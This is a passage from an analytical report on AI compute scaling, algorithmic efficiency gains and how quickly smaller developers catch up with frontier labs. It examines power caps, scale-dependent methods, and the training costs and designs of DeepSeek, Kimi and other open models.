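Under the cap, the loss gap shrinks by 19% a year, since 3.92^(−0.155) = 0.81. On any scale that is linear in log compute, such as orders of magnitude of error, the gap stays constant, and the leader keeps making 30% fewer errors. The leader's time horizon also stays 2.8 times as long as the follower's, but the difference grows from about two hours to about nine hundred. Whether the follower is converging, keeping pace or falling behind therefore depends on the measure.

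By the last section's formula, the follower reaches any level of effective compute about 20 months after the leader. The choice between meek and mighty measures doesn't change this lag, so it doesn't affect when smaller actors get a capability, but it does affect how much the leader's 20 months are worth. Where harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, as it may for some dangerous capabilities, the lag is the more useful number.

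Without a cap, the same formulas imply that the follower's lag in years can grow even while the gap in loss closes. In the original scenario with two $1,000 developers, the follower needs 19.3 years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in ten. That lag of more than nine years keeps growing by almost a year each year. The gap in any other meek measure can also close while the lag grows.

The cap also lets the leader and follower converge on more measures, because it fixes the ratio of their compute. With that ratio fixed, they converge on a measure without a ceiling if it grows more slowly than log C, whereas without the cap it would have to grow more slowly than log log C, a much stricter condition. The cap therefore makes the leader's advantage less durable, though it does not bring the follower any capability sooner.

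The table's figures assume that algorithmic progress continues at 2.8-fold a year after the cap. Whitfill and colleagues instead treat experiments as the input to better algorithms, so that growth in algorithmic efficiency is proportional to growth in experimental compute. Under their equation, if compute growth fell from fivefold a year to 1.4-fold, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 1.24-fold a year. The loss gap would then shrink by 8% a year instead of 19%, and the follower's lag would rise from 20 months to about four years. This result depends on their assumption that AI researchers cannot keep up the pace without more compute.

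The estimate for time horizons is uncertain because it uses 30 data points from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They also found weak signs that returns to compute diminish at the top of the range. If returns do diminish, the leader's 2.8-fold advantage would shrink over time.

### When models learn from more than human text

The loss argument works because the leader's and follower's models both learn to predict text from a fixed body of human writing, and there is a limit to how well any model can do that. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success, and on synthetic data written by other models. The leader can then use its extra compute to give its model experience that the follower's model never gets. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain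 whether their result holds under these conditions.

Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of calculation, and a model that cannot do the calculation has a loss 3 units higher on each of those tokens. Its average loss is only 0.003 higher, which is less than the gap in the table after ten years under a cap.

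Board games offer some evidence on reinforcement learning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns entirely by playing against itself. The models' ratings on the Elo scale used in chess rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes, so a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute means that strength is a power law in compute.

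By Jones's figures, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, and one with ten times as much should win about 95%. If the tenfold ratio held, the leader would keep winning at that rate, however much both players improved. This is the exception to the argument that bounded measures favour followers. In the winner-takes-all contests described earlier, and in attacking or defending a computer network, a shrinking difference in quality may still decide the result every time.

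This advantage ends once play is perfect. On the 9 × 9 board, the largest that Jones used, one consumer graphics card reaches perfect play in about three hours, and more compute can't improve on that. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed by seven. How long a compute lead lasts in other fields depends on whether performance has a similar limit and how far away it is. Nobody knows this for research or software engineering.

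Jones also found that a player with a tenth of its rival's training compute could match that rival by using about 15 times as much compute on each move. If this carried over to language models, a follower could match a leader on a few important tasks by using more compute on each one, but doing so for millions of users would be expensive.

### How long convergence takes

Even where the performance of small and large developers converges, the process can take years. In the $1,000 scenario, the loss gap takes about six years after its peak to halve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* includes a stylised projection for METR's tasks. In it, the leader and follower start level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's published formulas, the gap in success rates peaks at about 10 percentage points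 in early 2025 for four-minute tasks, 34 points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks, and 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks. The one-hour gap does not fall to 3 points until 2033.

The leaders' advantage peaks later and is larger on longer tasks. At any date, followers will have nearly caught up on short tasks, while leaders will be far ahead on the longest tasks that any model can do. Both papers would lead us to expect small models to match large ones on last year's benchmarks, and such results are little guide to how the models compare on this year's hardest work.

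## How fast is efficiency improving, and do small developers get the same gains?

Published estimates of how much algorithmic progress improves compute efficiency range from about threefold to more than tenfold a year, and the largest gains of the past decade seem to have gone mainly to developers with the most compute. The calculations so far mostly assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year and that developers of every size get the same gain, but both assumptions are uncertain.

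The estimates differ partly because researchers measure two different things. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the best models each year if training compute stayed fixed. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already had. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 operations, and a year later someone reaches it with 10^24, catch-up progress for that year is tenfold. Catch-up progress bears more directly on proliferation because it determines when developers behind the frontier can train a model with a known capability.

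Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the capability is possible, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first developer may also have used more compute than it needed, which makes the followers' saving look larger.

### From threefold to tenfold and beyond

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho that compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimates a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell which made them better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a note in which Parker Whitfill argues that correcting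 for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

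The range around the sixfold estimate runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is estimated from only twelve models. The value of k matters because if more compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated k from every model with a known training compute, they got about threefold, though they expect this method to underestimate the gain.

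They also measured catch-up directly by sorting models into ten narrow bands of capability, finding the first model in each band, and looking for later models in the same band that had used less compute. The annual reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Because the bands overlap, these are not ten independent results.

For models released from 2023 to 2025, the same approach gives an improvement of about 16-fold a year using the median across capability levels, and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average. Rates this high depend a lot on individual models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to an improvement of 5^12 a year, which is more than 200 million-fold. The gap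 arose because xAI used more compute than OpenAI, not because algorithms improved fivefold in a month.

Other problems inflate the catch-up figures. Developers of later models have had more time to train for the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, save on training compute partly by using more compute per answer. And if a model learned from a stronger model's outputs, its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Still, threefold is probably too low for catch-up, because it excludes everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

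The choice of rate matters a great deal for followers. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the frontier developer's compute needed a 120-fold gain from efficiency alone:

| Estimate | Annual gain (range) | Follower's wait in years (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pretraining | 3 | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, frontier | 6 (1–50) | 2.7 (1.2–never) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct catch-up | 10 (2–400) | 2.1 (0.8–6.9) |

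The waits are calculated here from the annual gains, on the assumption that efficiency improves at the same rate at every level of compute. Ho and colleagues also assume this because they had too little data to test it.

### Many small gains that do not add up

Gundlach and colleagues, from the MIT group that wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, did test it. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it contributes. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's result.

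The test model was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Most components contributed little:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
| Newer normalisation, applied earlier in each layer | 1.87 |
| Newer optimiser (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67 |
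| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency improvement over an LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues found only a 7.9-fold improvement when they compared the two complete models. They suggest that parts of a modern model depend on one another, so removing one hurts performance more than adding it originally helped.

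Some methods are hard to test in small models, so they took estimates for these from other papers. They allowed a factor of two for mixture of experts (a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token), three for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total gain to about 76-fold, while the 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

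### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods whose advantage depends on the size of the training run. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each. The curves were 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for a Transformer with 2017-era components, where C is training compute in FLOP, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

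The compute-equivalent gain is therefore a function of compute. Suppose a Transformer trains with C operations and an LSTM needs C_L to reach the same loss. Then

39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

and solving for the ratio gives

C_L / C ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Times as much compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 280 |
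| 10^22 | 1,300 |
| 10^24 | 5,800 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The components developers have added to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent, so they help about as much in small runs as in large ones.

A second gain that grows with compute came from correcting earlier advice about model size. The Kaplan study, discussed in the last section, led developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study showed that they should increase data about as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gain from this correction, assuming developers had followed Kaplan's advice exactly. The gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Anyone could read the new advice, but a developer training at 10^20 operations gained little from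 it.

At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, 88% of the total. Better data or many small innovations may explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

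Algorithmic efficiency improved much less for small training runs. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became perhaps 20 times more efficient over eleven years, or about 1.3 times a year, while a decade of Moore's law made hardware 32 times better. At that rate of algorithmic improvement, the follower in the earlier example would wait almost 18 years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

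The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10^17 operations to train. The 2023 figures therefore extend the curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger, where a small error in an exponent greatly changes the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

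The comparison also relies on a single one-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The result for the Chinchilla correction has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

The experiments leave out datasets and post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. They also refer to a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, whose title suggests a quite different explanation for recent gains.

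Some evidence suggests that newer methods also favour large runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one giving a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Reinforcement learning probably also works better in large models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before rewards can reinforce the success. Forethought calls the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive.

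At least one method seems to help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering low-quality text out of the training data becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all. A gain like that would narrow the gap between followers and leaders.

### How much less do followers get?

Serious followers face a smaller problem than the 18-year wait suggests, because none of them trains at 10^16 operations. Suppose researchers found a successor to the Transformer that had no advantage at 10^20 operations, but whose advantage grew with training compute at the same rate as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. A frontier developer training at 10^26 operations would get a 93-fold gain, a follower at 10^25 would get 44-fold, a university at 10^22 would get 4.5-fold, and a hobbyist at 10^20 would get none.

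The frontier developer's lead over the follower, measured in the old method's compute, would grow from tenfold to 21-fold. But the follower would also gain, all at once, more than three years of progress at the usual threefold annual rate. A scale-dependent method can therefore help a well-funded follower reach a capability sooner, even as it widens the leader's advantage. It does much less to increase the number of actors who can train a model with that capability, because the smallest developers gain little or nothing.

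The models that set records for low training compute mostly come from companies with large budgets. A catch-up estimate of tenfold per year therefore describes what those companies can do, and is weak evidence about university labs.

### When compute stops growing

If some efficiency gains depend on larger runs, a power cap could slow measured algorithmic progress even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate why with a series of Transformers that use the same methods but get larger every year. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

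If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as at a capped site, the 63% would fall to about 12%. The earlier tables may therefore overstate the frontier developer's progress, because they kept algorithmic progress at threefold a year after the cap. But the slowdown might be delayed, because training runs could keep growing for about three years inside a capped gigawatt site.

Followers would still get these gains under a cap on the largest sites. A follower that grows from 10^24 to 10^25 operations gets the extra benefit of the Transformer at that scale, just as the leaders did. The leaders, whose compute has almost stopped growing, get little further benefit. As in case B, the follower's lag shrinks, but it does not reach a given capability any sooner.

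Forethought finds that scale dependence could imply either slower or faster progress if total compute stays constant. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline rates, which suggests slower progress in future. But if different methods become useful at different scales, the past is also a less reliable guide, and today's scale may offer more undiscovered improvements than smaller scales did.

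### Finding new methods on a small budget

A cap could also slow progress by leaving researchers with too little compute for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated from the original papers how many operations the experiments used and how powerful the hardware was.

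Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. If a rule had limited researchers to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100s, about half of them would still have been possible. At Colossus 2's efficiency, eight H100s draw about 7 kilowatts. Barnett, who favours slowing AI development, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

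However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the median innovation would require 10^24 operations in 2028, on hardware equivalent to about a thousand H100s. That is a lot for a university, but the capped gigawatt site from the first section could perform that many operations in under an hour.

These figures understate how much compute research uses in practice. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed ideas, most later tests at larger scale, and closed laboratories' unpublished work. He also left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

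Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but the ablations show that some matter more than others. The two changes that mattered most in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues are both on the list, and they took very different amounts of compute to discover. The Transformer was already several times better than an LSTM in tiny experiments, so a small team could discover it. The Chinchilla correction makes little difference below about 10^20 operations, and the study behind it used about 10^23, more than 2,000 times as many as the Transformer paper.

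Some innovations need a large cluster even though they use few operations. One method for splitting a model across many chips required hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s, because the researchers had to show that it worked at that size. A tight cap on research hardware would have prevented this work, but a developer with eight chips would have had no use for the method. Many discoveries that a cap on the largest sites would prevent may also be of no use to small developers. If a method's advantage appears only in runs larger than the cap allows, losing it would hold back the leaders long before it affected anyone training at a hundredth of their scale.

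## What do DeepSeek and later low-cost models show?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower that made up for a shortage of compute with better methods. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, both with open weights. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). DeepSeek published its methods in unusual detail, and some of its rivals have since done the same for much larger models, so outsiders can check much of this account.

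### How V3 saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. The model then combines their outputs, weighted by score.

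Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as much computation per token. The real saving is smaller, because that model would also have performed better. The estimates in the last section of the gain from using only some of the parameters on each token range from twofold to 20-fold.

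A mixture of experts is hard to train well because the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. V3 keeps only a very small penalty as a safeguard.

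V3 also saves memory. A language model produces each new token by drawing on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which runs in many parallel copies, or heads. For every earlier token, each head in each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so this cache grows with the length of the text. V3's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short compressed vector for all the heads, plus a small key that records the token's position, and rebuilds the rest when needed. For example, 100 heads with 100 numbers in each list would store 20,000 numbers per token in every layer, while a compressed vector might hold a few hundred. This mainly reduces the cost of running the model, while the savings in training come from the mixture of experts.

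DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more precise 16-bit numbers. Chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take up half the memory. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek mixed the two precisions. It describes V3 as the first proof that this approach works for an extremely large model. DeepSeek also had chips exchange data while computing, so most of this communication doesn't slow training.

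Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours. That works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, or a third of the chip's peak 16-bit rate and a sixth of its peak 8-bit rate. A third of the 16-bit peak is ordinary for a large run, so V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations. Moving data between experts probably offset some of the speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic.

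### Sparse attention

Later versions needed less computation to process long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in 2025, uses a small component called an indexer to quickly score the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores.

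*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds two kinds of compression. In some layers, the model merges neighbouring cache entries and the indexer selects which merged entries to read. In others, the model merges much larger groups and reads every merged entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes running the smaller version, V4-Flash, on two Nvidia B200 chips. It reports that 21 of V4-Flash's layers select at most 512 entries each and that another 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of text, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries.

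For a text of that length, DeepSeek estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache memory of its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the memory. These savings matter most for agents and other uses that build up long texts. In a short conversation, attention accounts for little of the computation, and V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, does about a third more computation per token than V3.

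### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pretraining accounted for 96% of the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. Training on longer texts took 119,000 GPU hours, and post-training took only 5,000. Training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and pretraining took less than two months.

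The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million hours. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's design follows the known scaling laws. This check covers only the compute needed to train such a model and does not explain why V3 performed as well as it did.

The sum is much less than DeepSeek spent to get V3:

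- DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.
- The rent is hypothetical. As Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out, DeepSeek did not rent the servers. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that it had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips for V3 alone would cost about $41 million.
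- Staff are missing. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 37 of them in the middle of that range would cost as much in a year as the whole run.
- V3 also builds on other models. DeepSeek had tested its attention and expert designs in V2, and V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose training is not part of the sum.
- Data from other companies' models would not appear in it either. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

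The $5.6 million is better understood as what it would cost a developer who already has the data, code and chips to repeat the final training run. That figure matters for proliferation because a second developer can skip much of the research if the first publishes it. But the second developer still needs people who can make the methods work.

A power cap on the largest sites would not have affected this run. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 2,048 chips would draw less than 2 MW, and the reported fleet of 50,000 would draw about 43 MW.

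### R1 and o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and R1 followed four months later. In a note to its essay, Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reinforcement learning on top.

Most of R1's total compute comes from V3, and on Epoch AI's assumption most of o1's comes from GPT-4o. The tenfold difference therefore mainly compares the two base models and is little evidence of how efficiently either company taught its model to reason. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer would need about half as much compute to match GPT-4o seven months later. At tenfold a year, the median catch-up rate that Ho and colleagues found,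 it would need about a quarter. If Epoch AI's guess is right and the models are equally good, DeepSeek did between 2.6 and 5 times better than the trend, but a guess about a secret training run could plausibly be off by that much.

Amodei thinks R1 was easy to produce once V3 existed. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong base model could afford that. He expected this to change quickly as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Spending has probably risen, but in 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot were still producing strong reasoning models.

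One reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that he had ignored R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero more important than R1. R1-Zero suggests that a follower with a good base model can develop reasoning without copying a leader's reasoning, though the base model may have learned from other models' text.

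### Did DeepSeek beat the trend?

Amodei argues that V3 was "on-trend at best". He guesses that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote his essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He judges V3 to be worse than the leading US models, and estimates that a model at its level should cost about half as much to train as one at theirs. A model like V3 should therefore have cost up to eight times less to train than those US models.

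Amodei gives Sonnet's cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3's official run. He estimates that V3 is 7 to 10 months newer than Sonnet. The table shows how much cheaper V3 should have been because of that gap, under different assumptions.

| Annual fall in cost | Expected ratio if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected ratio if V3 is a factor of two behind |
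|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.8–4.5 | 5.7–8.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–14 |

Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends largely on how good it was. At Amodei's fourfold rate, V3 was roughly on trend if it was a factor of two behind Sonnet, and ahead if the two were equal. DeepSeek reported that V3 was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on standard benchmarks, though slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks. Amodei, whose company sells Sonnet, found Sonnet much better at real-world coding. The faster rates from the last section would put V3 on or below the trend in most cases.

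Amodei was also defending a policy, stronger controls on chip exports to China. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which also supports export controls, similarly argues that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that leading US companies constantly look for them too. But the table and the check against scaling formulas can both be explained without a large jump in efficiency. V3 may have been two or three times cheaper than the trend predicted, far less than the hundredfold difference implied by comparing $6 million with the billions that US companies spend in total.

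A Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost, which Amodei acknowledges was new. V3's open weights also gave many more people access to the capability, whether or not the model was ahead of the trend.

### Are the newest open models still cheap?

Flagship models have grown. Moonshot AI, an Alibaba-backed company in Beijing, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with a trillion parameters, and the company's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a successor with 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The table estimates their pretraining compute at six operations per active parameter per token, and their pretraining cost at V3's cost per operation.

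| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Cost at V3's rate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 15.5–33 (assumed) | 10–21 | 16–33 |

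The figures for K3 assume it trained on at least as many tokens as K2 and no more than V4-Pro. All the estimates ignore the operations spent on attention, and the costs leave out everything DeepSeek left out for V3. For K2, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* relays a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that training cost about $4.6 million. That is close to the estimate of $4.8 million, so the reported figure probably covers only the final run.

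On these estimates, pretraining a flagship open model now costs three to six times as much as pretraining V3 did, but the cost is small compared with the leading developers' budgets. V4-Pro took about a tenth of the 10^26 operations that the first section gave for recent frontier models. Many companies could afford $16 million for a single run, though a university could not easily do so.

V4-Flash shows that DeepSeek can now reach its older level of capability with less compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks, and its pretraining used an estimated three quarters of V3's compute. DeepSeek's models thus show both the access effect and the performance effect. The company used better methods to make a small model as good as its old large one, and combined them with three times V3's compute to make a better large one.

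Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the new design and better training recipes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in turning compute into capability. If so, Moonshot could have matched K2 with 40% of the compute. Instead it gave K3 more than three times as many active parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the release, interprets the company's plan as an argument that pretraining has to scale up alongside reinforcement learning. Amodei expected the leading companies to use cheaper training this way, and Moonshot, a follower, has done the same.

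K3 gains some of its efficiency by using a smaller share of its experts for each token, 16 out of 896, and by limiting the growth of its attention cache. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from K3's published configuration that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which summarises the earlier text in a state of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Moonshot had used nearly the same ratio of the two layer types in a model with 48 billion parameters, so it could try out the design at a 58th of K3's size.

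Prices to users have not stayed especially low. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes the model as only slightly cheaper than its Western rivals. K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, costs $2 and $10. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it has the same total and active parameter counts as K3, so the one-third price cut came from cheaper operation or a lower margin. Because prices also depend on operating costs and margins, they are a poor guide to the cost of training.

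K3.1 Pro also shows why pretraining estimates increasingly leave out part of the cost. It is a further-trained K3, and Moonshot says it used significantly more compute in post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody had independently checked the company's results at launch, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

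Governments pay for such projects too. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, from the South Korean government's programme to develop national AI models. Its developers planned to pretrain it for around 70 days on 512 B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H800, so the plan equals about two million H800-hours, less than V3 used. Twenty months after V3, a national programme could plan to train a model of about the same size on a quarter as many chips. The programme was not a small actor, since it had state backing and an earlier model to build on.

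### How the methods spread

Open developers have adopted each other's ideas quickly. The 24 layers of K3 that keep a growing cache use a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot had already used a modified form of Muon to keep the training of its trillion-parameter K2 model stable. The Korean team cites Moonshot's experiments as a reason for using 64 attention heads in A.X K2.

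Developers now release more than papers and weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists three pieces of training infrastructure that Moonshot published with K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a family of six models, unrelated to K3 despite its name. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The family comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code for each step and 380 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A new team could learn from these files what a technical report leaves out, such as how training went at each stage.

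Followers can also reconstruct methods from limited information. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But after learning a method, a follower still needs perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

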